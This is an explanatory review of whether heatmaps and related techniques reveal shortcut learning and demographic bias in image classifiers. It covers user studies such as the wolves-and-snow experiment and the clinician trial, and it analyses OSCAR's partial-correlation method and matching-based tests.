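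The same method name can also refer to different procedures. The version of SHAP that did well on chest X-rays hides and reveals whole segments, while the version Zhou and colleagues used computes gradients for individual pixels. Clark and colleagues tested a version similar to Zhou's and found that it highlighted meaningless watermarks. Zhou and colleagues would not have noticed this problem because all the networks they scored relied on the artefact, so SHAP's good result on watermarks in their study may reflect a general tendency to highlight watermarks.

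The most important difference between these tests and a real audit is that the researchers already knew what the shortcut was. In most of the tests, they chose images that contained it and measured the heatmap in exactly the right place. Adebayo and colleagues' advice for confirming a visible shortcut requires the same knowledge, because the auditor has to choose images with the suspected feature and compute the heatmap for the class that it marks. Good results under these conditions show that heatmaps can help to check a suspicion, but not how often an auditor would form the right suspicion from heatmaps alone.

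Recent benchmarks mostly share this limitation. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a coloured patch in the corner of some training photographs of dogs, then added it to photographs of ships. Its method finds the training image that most harmed a prediction and maps the pixels responsible. As the patch became more common in training, a larger share of the map's brightest tenth of pixels fell inside it. But the researchers knew where to look, and the patch was easy to see and confined to one corner.

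*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) describes less encouraging results from an earlier benchmark, in which the task was to recognise tetrominoes, the shapes in Tetris. Heatmap methods did not highlight the shapes consistently, and edge detectors, which do not use the model, sometimes did better.

A method that finds a planted shortcut may still measure its strength poorly. In Hinns and Martens's experiment, the watermark's average rank by importance among the parts of the image changed only from about 2.3, when it barely affected accuracy, to 1.5, when the network had learned nothing else.

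How strongly a model relies on a shortcut may be easier to measure with named concepts than with pixels. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses planted shortcuts of increasing strength to test a method that hides concepts from the model. The method's scores correlated with the model's reliance on the shortcut at 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on a collection of everyday scenes. The correlations were 0.27 and −0.42 for TCAV, an older method that measures how sensitive a model is to a concept defined by example images.

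Because results vary so much with the method and the artefact, Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before examining the real model, in which developers train a model that is certain to use a known feature and check that their heatmaps highlight it. Clark and colleagues' results suggest adding a second model, trained on images in which the same feature is equally common in every class. If its heatmaps highlight the feature just as strongly, then seeing the feature highlighted in the real model's heatmaps is not evidence of a shortcut.

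## Do people notice a biased model when they are shown heatmaps?

A heatmap that highlights a shortcut is useful only if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion. In an early experiment, almost all participants worked out what was wrong with a classifier once they had seen heatmaps, but in a much larger one, heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model's wrong predictions.

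### Wolves, huskies and foxes

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In their 20 training photographs, every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME heatmaps and answered again.

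| | Before the heatmaps | After the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The number of students who named the background more than doubled, but the heatmaps may not explain the whole increase. No comparison group saw the photographs twice without heatmaps, and asking people the same question again may suggest to them that their first answer was wrong. The ten photographs also included both mistakes that reveal the rule, and 12 students had thought of snow without any heatmap.

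Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with better controls in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Their 242 participants were lay people recruited online. Over three rounds, each participant studied 15 photographs together with the classifier's predictions. After each round, they predicted the classifier's output for seven new photographs, shown without heatmaps. The classifier was wrong on half of the photographs, so recognising the animal alone did not help. Some participants saw no heatmaps while studying, and others saw heatmaps computed without using the classifier.

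After the third round, participants who had studied without heatmaps predicted the classifier's output correctly 63% of the time. Accuracy was 84% with Grad-CAM and 78% with either occlusion or SmoothGrad, all significantly better than without heatmaps. Participants shown maps that ignored the classifier were correct 61% of the time, so the benefit didn't come merely from having something extra to look at. This is good evidence that heatmaps can help people with no special training understand a model that relies on snow.

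When Colin and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, none of the six heatmap methods significantly improved people's predictions. They suggest that the heatmaps failed because, as in the hair example, they showed where the network found its evidence but not what it responded to there. The highlighted regions of the two classes did look more alike in the fox task than in the tasks where heatmaps helped, which supports this explanation, but the study compared only three tasks. The fox network may also have had no rule as simple as "snow means wolf."

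### Would you deploy this model?

The user study in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* tested whether people would reject a biased model if they had to decide whether it should be used, which neither of the experiments above did. After measuring heatmaps of planted tags, stripes and blur by computer, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. According to the longer version of the study, 51 of them were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had little or no familiarity with the field.

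The researchers warned one of two groups that a model might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores for concepts (such as a hospital tag) that somebody had defined with example images, or a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for reliant models, which depended on a planted feature, and for normal ones.

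| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only people given both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the reliant model. With heatmaps, the median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, with or without a warning, which is little help to someone who has to approve or reject a single model.

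The median ratings suggest that heatmaps helped slightly more than this conclusion implies. People who saw no explanations and had no warning rated both models 4, while those with heatmaps rated the reliant model one point below the normal one. TCAV produced the same one-point difference among warned and unwarned users. The warned TCAV users rated the reliant model 2, but they also rated the normal model lower than the unwarned users did, so the low rating may partly reflect general suspicion. A one-point difference may not mean much, since warned participants without explanations rated the reliant model one point higher than the normal one.

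A deployment rating is also an indirect measure of whether someone noticed a shortcut. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) decided not to ask for one in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* because participants in their pilot studies had called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Some people who gave a 3 to a model that relied on the shortcut may therefore have noticed the shortcut and thought it tolerable.

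### Clinicians and a model that looked at bones

In a hospital, the person who sees a heatmap is usually making a decision about a patient rather than evaluating the model. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested this situation in a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

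The first two cases had no AI predictions and served as a baseline. The next six included predictions, some from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. Of the clinicians, 226 saw heatmaps of the X-ray with these predictions and the other 231 did not. The last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. In an example the University of Michigan published, the researchers had trained the model to predict age but presented it to clinicians as a pneumonia detector. Its heatmap for one patient highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine, because bone density changes with age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

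| Help from the model | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 |

With heatmaps, clinicians regained only about a fifth of the accuracy they had lost to the biased model, and Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement, 2.3 points before rounding, was not statistically significant. The study doesn't rule out a small benefit, but clinicians who noticed the problem and ignored the model should have returned to about 73% accuracy, and as a group they stayed well below that. Most of the loss without heatmaps came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have.

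The researchers had expected the heatmaps to work. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they had chosen explanations they considered obvious, in which the heatmap highlighted only parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. A clinician could see that the highlighted areas were outside the lungs without guessing that the model was using age.

The experiment measured diagnoses, so it can't show why the heatmaps failed. Some clinicians may not have looked at them closely or understood them. Others may have noticed the bones and trusted the prediction anyway. The study was also an online survey with no real patients. Khera and colleagues, in an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, expect errors from relying on AI to be more common under the time pressure of real clinical work.

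### What the students had that the clinicians lacked

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single difference can explain their results.

| Study | Participants | What the model relied on | What participants had to do | Effect of heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | 27 students of machine learning | Snow | Say how the model works | Most named the snow |
| Colin and colleagues | 242 lay people | Snow and other backgrounds | Predict the model's output | Clearly better predictions |
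| Adebayo and colleagues | 200 people with mixed experience | Planted feature | Rate the model for deployment | Lower rating, but no rejection |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians | Age, for example | Diagnose a patient | No significant protection |

Expertise does not fully explain who notices a biased model. Lay participants in Colin and colleagues' study benefited from heatmaps, so people don't need training in machine learning when the cue is as obvious as snow. The clinicians knew far more about X-rays than the students knew about wolves, but this didn't help them notice the bias. They may have lacked knowledge about AI's limitations, since about two thirds of them were unaware that AI models can be systematically biased against groups of patients.

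The clinicians also had less opportunity to spot a pattern. The students saw ten photographs of two kinds of animal, including two that the model misclassified, and could compare them. The clinicians saw one patient at a time, with predictions from standard and biased models mixed together. A heatmap over the bones of one elderly patient doesn't show that the model treats all elderly patients alike. A clinician would have to compare old and young patients to discover that, and would have no reason to do so while diagnosing one of them.

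The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to warn people about the risk of bias. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, a warning didn't change the median rating that heatmap users gave a model that relied on a confounder. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that warnings reduced a biased AI's influence on people who were classifying fictitious tissue samples with its help. Those participants had no heatmaps, so the experiments don't show whether a warning makes people read a heatmap more critically.

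Snow, wires and text tags are also things everyone can name. To test biases that are harder to find, Sixt and colleagues made artificial pictures of two block-shaped animals that differed in leg position. The animals' colour and the shape of their blocks also tended to differ between the classes, and the classifier used both. Since colour and shape occupy the same pixels, the researchers expected heatmaps to work poorly and tested two other kinds of explanation on 240 lay people. One showed how an image would have to change to change the classifier's output. The other showed groups of image regions that software had identified as concepts.

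The altered images did about as well overall as a simple grid of pictures sorted by the classifier's output, and they helped with some features. The automatically found concepts did worse than the grid. That makes the good result for TCAV in Adebayo and colleagues' study less encouraging, because somebody had defined the concepts in advance there. The findings also suggest comparing heatmaps with sorted images, which most heatmap studies don't do. A developer can sort images by a model's output in minutes, so a heatmap is worth the extra effort only if it reveals something that the sorted images do not.

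### Do newer studies agree?

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models, mostly heatmaps and other attribution methods. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it, which is a drawback when the model is biased.

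In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted the model's prediction in 86% of the cases it had been set up to misclassify. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to discourage uncritical acceptance, for instance by presenting contrasting arguments. The studies in the review are mostly small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of them as having a high risk of bias.

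Two of the better studies suggest that heatmaps add little even when the model is good. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps, but the gain from adding heatmaps was not significant. In the other, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of radiography, found that participants' accuracy generally fell when they saw a heatmap by itself and rose again when they saw the model's diagnosis and its confidence.

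If clinicians can't be relied on to spot wrong predictions, software could hide the ones that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, without heatmaps, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. For conditions on which the model was mostly wrong, 62% of treatment decisions were correct without AI (95% confidence interval 47% to 75%), compared with 50% (36% to 65%) when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" partly restored accuracy, but clinicians then left more patients without a treatment they needed than they did without AI.

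## Can comparing heatmaps across models reveal a demographic shortcut?

A disease classifier's heatmap may highlight parts of a brain scan that differ between men and women without anyone recognising them as signs of sex. A neural network trained to predict sex can find those signs, and its heatmaps might show where they are. If the disease classifier's heatmaps highlight the same places, the classifier may be using sex as a shortcut. A group at King's College London has developed this idea in three studies.

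### Sex and race in brain scans

*Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that detect Alzheimer's disease on MRI scans. The researchers first checked that networks could predict sex and race from scans in three public collections. The F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, was about 0.9 for sex. For race, it was between 0.77 and 0.93 for Black patients, although each test set contained only 17 to 39 of them.

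The researchers then trained Alzheimer's classifiers on data in which sex or race was correlated with the disease, and tested them on data with the opposite pattern. These classifiers did worse than classifiers whose training and test data had the same mix, particularly at recognising Alzheimer's patients. The researchers had trouble finding any common pattern in the heatmaps that would explain this.

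So they compared the heatmaps numerically. They aligned each Grad-CAM map with an anatomical atlas, ranked the atlas regions by their average score, and averaged the ranks over all patients. This gave one list of ranks for the biased classifier, $r^{\text{bias}}$, one for the network that predicted sex or race, $r^{\text{attr}}$, and one for the classifier trained on the ordinary mix, $r^{\text{base}}$. They then correlated two differences:

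$$r^{\text{bias}} - r^{\text{base}} \quad\text{and}\quad r^{\text{attr}} - r^{\text{base}}$$

For ResNet50, a convolutional network, the correlation was 0.85 and 0.59 on two datasets biased by sex, and 0.32 on one biased by race. For a transformer, it was 0.66, 0.67 and 0.08 on the same datasets, respectively.

The higher correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both differences subtract the same list. Suppose the three lists are unrelated and each has variance $\sigma^2$. Each difference then has variance $2\sigma^2$, and the two share a covariance of $\sigma^2$, so they correlate at 0.5 by construction. The researchers ran a permutation test to allow for this, and only three of the six results were significant. Two of these were the 0.85 and the 0.66, both from the first sex-biased dataset. Surprisingly, the third was the transformer's 0.08 for race, which is too small to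 be much evidence of a shared pattern.

### How OSCAR compares three models

In December 2025, Achara and colleagues replaced the two differences with a better measure in a method called OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations).

1. Besides the audited model, train two more. The attribute model predicts the sensitive attribute. The reference model does the same task as the audited model, but learns from data in which attribute and label are roughly unrelated.
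2. Compute a heatmap from each model for every test image. Divide it into regions, such as the cells of a grid, and average the scores within each region.
3. Rank the regions of each image from 1 (most important) downwards, and take each region's median rank over all images. Each model now has a single list of ranks.
4. Predict the audited model's list from the reference model's by linear regression, and keep the errors of this prediction, $e^A$. Do the same for the attribute model's list to get $e^S$.
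5. Correlate the two sets of errors over the regions $r$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_r e^A_r\, e^S_r}{\sqrt{\sum_r (e^A_r)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_r (e^S_r)^2}}$$

The score $\rho$ is a partial correlation. It is high if the audited model departs from the reference model in the same regions as the attribute model does. Unlike the correlation of differences, it is close to 0 for unrelated lists. Each product $e^A_r\,e^S_r$ is region $r$'s contribution to the total, and OSCAR colours the image by these contributions to show where the shortcut might be.

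For example, imagine a hair-colour classifier and a face with only five regions.

| Region | Rank, reference | Rank, gender model | Rank, audited | $e^S$ | $e^A$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Forehead | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Eyes | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mouth | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2.0 | −2.1 | 4.2 |
| Background | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

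The products sum to 9.0 and the squared errors sum to 10 and 9.9, so $\rho = 9.0/\sqrt{99} \approx 0.90$. The mouth contributes most, as we would expect if the classifier were using gender.

But the background contributes 40% of the total, even though all three models rank it last. The gender model's ranks don't follow the reference model's overall, so the regression can't predict that both models rank the background last. A brightly coloured region on the contribution map may therefore be one that neither model uses. In a later study, Achara and colleagues separated regions that both models gave more importance than expected from regions that both gave less. Recognisable structures, such as faces and the shadow of the breasts, appeared mainly in the maps of the first kind. The maps of the second kind were mostly diffuse or concentrated at the borders of the image.

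### What happened as the training data became more balanced

OSCAR's developers tested it on hair colour in CelebA, with gender as the attribute, and on pleural effusion in CheXpert and Alzheimer's disease in ADNI, a brain-scan collection, with sex as the attribute. They made the associations extreme. Of 10,000 training photographs from CelebA, only 25 showed blond men and 25 showed women who weren't blond. CheXpert had the same numbers of exceptions, with most effusions in women. The resulting models clearly relied on the shortcut, with ResNet50's worst-group accuracy at 21% on CelebA and 26% on CheXpert.

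With ResNet50, the partial correlation was about 0.96 on CelebA, 0.90 on CheXpert and 0.89 on ADNI. The size and shape of the regions made little difference. InceptionV3 gave somewhat lower values, about 0.85 on CelebA and 0.76 to 0.80 on CheXpert.

The researchers then raised the share of exceptions in the training data in steps, up to 40%. Worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, dropping below zero on CelebA and approaching zero on CheXpert. They interpret the change of sign as a hint that cues to gender have definite locations in a face, while cues to sex are spread over an X-ray. The contribution maps are consistent with this. On CelebA they highlighted the lower part of the face when the association was strong and shifted towards the hair as it weakened. Müller and colleagues could not see this pattern in the heatmaps of their own hair-colour network. On CheXpert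 the contributions were scattered. The researchers suggest that these contributions may partly reflect shadows from breast tissue, but caution that such human explanations need not match what the models do.

The experiment's design partly explains why the correlation falls. As the audited model's training data approach those of the reference model, the audited model becomes another copy of it, and the differences between them become mostly noise. The experiments also vary only the association with gender or sex. A model that relied on something else, such as a hospital tag, would also differ from the reference, and the study doesn't test whether those differences could resemble the sex model's by chance.

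The result also depends heavily on the reference model. On CheXpert, the plain correlation between the audited model's ranks and the sex model's ranks hardly changed as the researchers balanced the data. The two models' heatmaps were about as similar with a strong shortcut as without one, so only the comparison with the reference model distinguished the two.

### The attribute was just as easy to read from a balanced model

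OSCAR's developers also measured how well each model's features predict the attribute.

| Dataset and network | AUC, strongly biased training | AUC, balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet50 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| CheXpert, ResNet50 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| ADNI, ResNet50 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

Gender was almost equally easy to read from the two CelebA versions of ResNet50, although only one of them failed badly on the groups that didn't fit the pattern. An auditor who looked only at how the models encoded gender would have judged them alike. InceptionV3 on CheXpert is the exception, since its encoding of sex weakened noticeably.

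The researchers also removed from the features the one direction that best predicted the attribute. This barely changed the predictions, even for models that had been shown to rely on the shortcut. Kim and colleagues' similar subtraction test could therefore miss a shortcut too.

### Do all images have the same shortcut regions?

Like an average heatmap, a median over all images can hide a rare shortcut or one whose position varies. In August 2026, Achara and colleagues therefore extended OSCAR to compute the partial correlation separately for each image. Each image gets a shortcut map, which shows where the audited model agrees with the attribute model after adjusting for the reference, and a task map, which shows where it agrees with the reference after adjusting for the attribute model. Spectral Relevance Analysis sorts ordinary heatmaps into groups, whereas this method describes each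 pair of maps as a mixture of eight recurring patterns, so one image can belong partly to several.

The researchers used CelebA, CheXpert and three other datasets. Waterbirds contains images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, Camelyon17 contains tissue samples from several medical centres, and ISIC2019 contains photographs of skin lesions from different sources. They trained a ResNet50 and a vision transformer on a biased version of each dataset. The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was 24 to 42 percentage points for these models, compared with 3 to 28 points for the reference models.

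Some of the patterns would be useful to an auditor. Of the ten CelebA photographs that most strongly expressed one pattern, nine showed men and eight showed blond people, and the classifier misclassified nine of the ten. The researchers chose to display patterns with high error rates, so most patterns will be less striking.

To test the patterns more systematically, they used half of the test images to estimate how often the classifier was wrong for each pattern, then ranked the other half by expected risk. The riskiest fifth contained between 32% and 74% of all errors, depending on the dataset and network, while a random fifth would contain 20% on average.

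However, most of this success doesn't seem to come from detecting the attribute. When the researchers ranked images only by how closely the audited model agreed with the attribute model, the top fifth contained 17% to 37% of the errors. When they ranked images by how little the audited model agreed with the reference model, the top fifth contained 35% to 80%. This second ranking was the best of the six they compared in nine of ten cases.

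One possible reason is that the researchers computed each heatmap for the class its model predicted. If the audited model wrongly predicts "not blond" and the reference correctly predicts "blond", the two heatmaps show evidence for opposite answers and are likely to differ. Low agreement may then mostly reflect the models' different answers, and a developer with a reference model can find those images without heatmaps. The study does not compare its rankings with a list of images on which the models' predictions differ.

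### Hiding the supposed shortcut

If the shortcut map is right, covering the regions it highlights should make the audited model treat the groups more equally. Achara and colleagues covered an eighth of each image, choosing the regions with the highest shortcut contributions, those with the highest task contributions, or random ones. The table shows the results for the transformer, with regions taken from the recurring patterns. A positive number means the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups grew.

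| Dataset | Gap before, in points | Shortcut regions covered | Task regions covered | Random regions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 23.7 | +4.4 | +50.7 | +8.8 |
| CheXpert | 36.9 | −7.3 | +21.4 | +23.2 |
| Waterbirds | 41.6 | +0.9 | +40.3 | +12.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 31.6 | +7.9 | +11.8 | +4.3 |
| ISIC2019 | 38.2 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −1.5 |

Covering the task regions usually hurt the model's performance badly, so the task maps do show evidence that the model needs. The shortcut maps were much less reliable. Covering their regions reduced the gap in only two of the five datasets, and on ISIC2019 covering the task regions reduced it just as much. The shortcut maps worked best on CheXpert, but when the researchers used each X-ray's own map instead of the recurring patterns, the gap grew by 3.2 points. With ResNet50, covering the shortcut regions on CheXpert reduced the gap by 5.9 points,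 barely more than the 5.7 points from covering random regions.

The large gaps suggest that the models had learned shortcuts, so these weak effects mean that covering the highlighted regions did not remove what the models were using. This is unsurprising on Waterbirds, where most of the background around the bird stays visible. On CheXpert, the shortcut and the disease may be hard to separate. The shortcut maps mostly highlighted areas outside the lungs, including below them, but some signs of effusion may be there too. The unfamiliar look of the covered patches may also have hurt the models' performance.

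Changing the model's internal features avoids the artificial patches, and it worked better. The researchers weakened features at locations with high shortcut contributions and strengthened those at locations with high task contributions. On average, this reduced the gap for every dataset and both networks, by 0.1 to 12.8 points. Weakening features at shuffled locations mostly had little effect or widened the gap, so the locations carry information. But weakening features at the shortcut locations without strengthening those at the task locations did not reliably help on Camelyon17 or ISIC2019, where stains, scanners or colour settings may mark an image's source across the whole image.

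A similar adjustment in the OSCAR study produced the most impressive result, raising ResNet50's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 21% to 75%, while randomly displaced maps left it at 21% on average. On CheXpert, the adjustment raised ResNet50's worst-group accuracy only from 26% to 30% and slightly lowered InceptionV3's. The CelebA result shows that the maps can be useful when the shortcut and the task evidence are in different regions, which is also the easiest case for an ordinary heatmap. It doesn't prove that the lower face alone contained the shortcut, because the adjustment could strengthen the hair's influence as well as weaken that of the rest of the face.

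### Neighbouring regions are not independent

Achara and colleagues tested whether a partial correlation could be due to chance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled lists correlated as strongly as the real ones. This test treats the regions as independent, but in a real heatmap, regions next to a bright one are usually bright too. Two smooth maps can therefore easily resemble each other by chance. Shuffling removes the smoothness, so the test can underestimate how often this happens.

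Researchers who compare brain maps are familiar with this problem. *The cellular correlates and adolescent reorganisation of cortical myelination networks*, a 2026 study of marmosets, warns that similarity between neighbouring areas can produce too many false positives, and tests its results against artificial maps that are as smooth as the real ones. The documentation *Spatial null models* calls plain shuffling a "naive" method because shuffling destroys the data's spatial structure.

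Grad-CAM's coarse grid makes the problem worse. Dividing the enlarged map into 16 by 16 cells gives 256 regions, but with ResNet50 the original map has only 7 by 7 cells, so the regions contain roughly 49 separate values at most. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a partial correlation would have to reach about 0.12 with 256 independent regions, about 0.28 with 49, and about 0.67 with ten. OSCAR's developers use the effective number of independent regions to explain why grids tend to give smaller p-values than other ways of dividing the image.

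So the shuffling test probably overstates significance. This matters little for correlations of 0.9 and above, which would be significant even with ten independent regions. It matters more for the weaker correlations of models trained on less biased data, and those are more likely in a real audit. The study also gives confidence intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the test images. These show how much the correlation would vary with other images, but not whether two smooth maps would correlate anyway.

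### The same region can contain different features

Two models' heatmaps can highlight the same place even when the models use different features there. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the heatmaps for two attributes overlap in *Attention IoU*. In CelebA, blond hair and wavy hair have similar associations with the label "male", but the heatmap for blond hair overlapped more with the heatmap for "male". The researchers take this as a sign of a bias that the labels alone do not explain. But they acknowledge that the overlap will also be high if the model uses different features in the same place, as in the earlier example of hair colour and length.

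OSCAR can also miss a real shortcut. Suppose the audited model is biased and recognises blond people by hair length, while the reference model uses hair colour. Both models' heatmaps highlight the hair, so the regression on the reference removes the region containing the shortcut. The gender model's heatmap may highlight the hair too, but the audited model's heatmap no longer has a difference from the reference that could match it.

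Some attributes may not have a location. Men's brains are larger on average, and *Classifying sex with volume-matched brain MRI* (Ebel, Domin and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that predicted sex with 84% accuracy from the volume inside the skull alone. OSCAR's sex model for brain scans was 79% accurate, so it might have learned little more than size. If so, its heatmap would still highlight some regions more than others, but the difference between the sexes wouldn't be located in those regions. Even when Ebel and colleagues compared men and women with equal brain volumes, their models reached more than 92% accuracy without depending on any single region.

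### Labels, balance and alignment

The comparison works only if the images are roughly aligned, so that a given region shows the same part of the face or body in every image. Cropped faces and chest X-rays meet this condition, and the researchers aligned the brain scans with an atlas. Tissue samples have no fixed layout, so a pattern of regions in them is harder to interpret.

A balanced reference model can also be hard to obtain. CelebA had only 1,374 photographs of blond men available for training, and the brain-scan collection had too few patients in some groups for a fully balanced set. Even balanced training does not guarantee an unbiased model. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* describes a network trained on ADNI scans balanced by age and sex. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on sick and healthy people, was still 87.6%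 for women and 79.1% for men. If a reference model also uses sex, adjusting for that model can hide part of the audited model's shortcut. OSCAR's developers therefore treat the reference as an approximation and describe their method's evidence as correlational.

Above all, the comparison requires someone to suspect an attribute and have labels for it. Achara and colleagues propose using other methods to suggest candidate attributes, then testing them one at a time. But anyone with such labels can also measure worst-group accuracy directly. OSCAR's developers did this to establish that their models had learned a shortcut before they computed any heatmaps.

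## Which tests can find or confirm a shortcut without a heatmap?

Measuring worst-group accuracy becomes impractical when there are many suspected confounders. With 19 attributes of two values each, there are more than 500,000 groups, and most would contain no images. Other tests can handle many attributes at once, and some don't require anyone to specify a suspected confounder.

### Matching sick patients with similar healthy ones

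*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) examined many possible confounders. Its dataset of 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai included five patient variables, such as age and recent falls, and 14 hospital variables, such as the scanner and whether the order was urgent. The image classifier detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78, but hospital variables alone predicted them with an AUC of 0.89. The same image features also distinguished the two most common scanner models with an AUC of 1.00.

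To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers compared the same 207 test X-rays with fractures against different sets of fracture-free X-rays. For each fracture, they chose the fracture-free X-ray that was most similar on a given set of variables.

| Variables used for matching | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables | 0.67 |
| All patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

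The last result is no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Badgeley, Zech and colleagues' 2018 preprint of the same title reports that the classifier raised false alarms on 49 of 209 randomly chosen X-rays and on 128 of 204 fully matched ones. The classifier therefore mostly flagged people whose records resembled those of fracture patients, whether or not they had a fracture.

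Matching only by age and sex, the obvious confounders, would have made this classifier look sound. The test also doesn't isolate a single confounder. For example, matching by symptoms evened out how often the two main scanners appeared, probably because the hospital sends patients with different symptoms to different departments.

Matched patients may also be harder to diagnose, since elderly people who have fallen can have other bone problems. That could explain part of the drop, but an AUC of 0.52 is barely better than chance, so the classifier was barely detecting fractures directly, if at all. It may have had little chance to learn them because the researchers had shrunk the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised each in ten numbers, which could easily lose a thin fracture line. A different hip-fracture model from Adelaide, which zoomed in on the joint at higher resolution, kept an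 AUC of 0.99 after matching. That hospital had recorded fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Matching evaluates a finished classifier. In shortcut testing, Brown and colleagues instead train many versions of a classifier that encode an attribute to different degrees, and check whether their fairness changes too. This addresses the problem that a model can encode an attribute without using it.

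Each version has two prediction layers on a shared backbone, one for the disease and one for the patient's age. Training adjusts the backbone's internal numbers $\theta$ in small steps of size $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{disease}} + \lambda\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{age}}\big)$$

$L_{\text{disease}}$ and $L_{\text{age}}$ are the penalties for wrong predictions. A positive $\lambda$ makes the backbone encode age more strongly, and a negative $\lambda$ reduces the age information it encodes. The researchers trained five models for each of 25 values of $\lambda$. They measured how strongly each backbone encoded age by the average error in predicting age, which could range from 6.4 years, for a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, for always guessing the average age.

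The researchers also measured each model's unfairness as how much its rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with the patient's age. They then computed the rank correlation between this unfairness and the error in predicting age. A negative correlation means that models that encode age more strongly tend to be less fair.

| Task | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
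|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | About zero | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne in skin photographs | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.07 |

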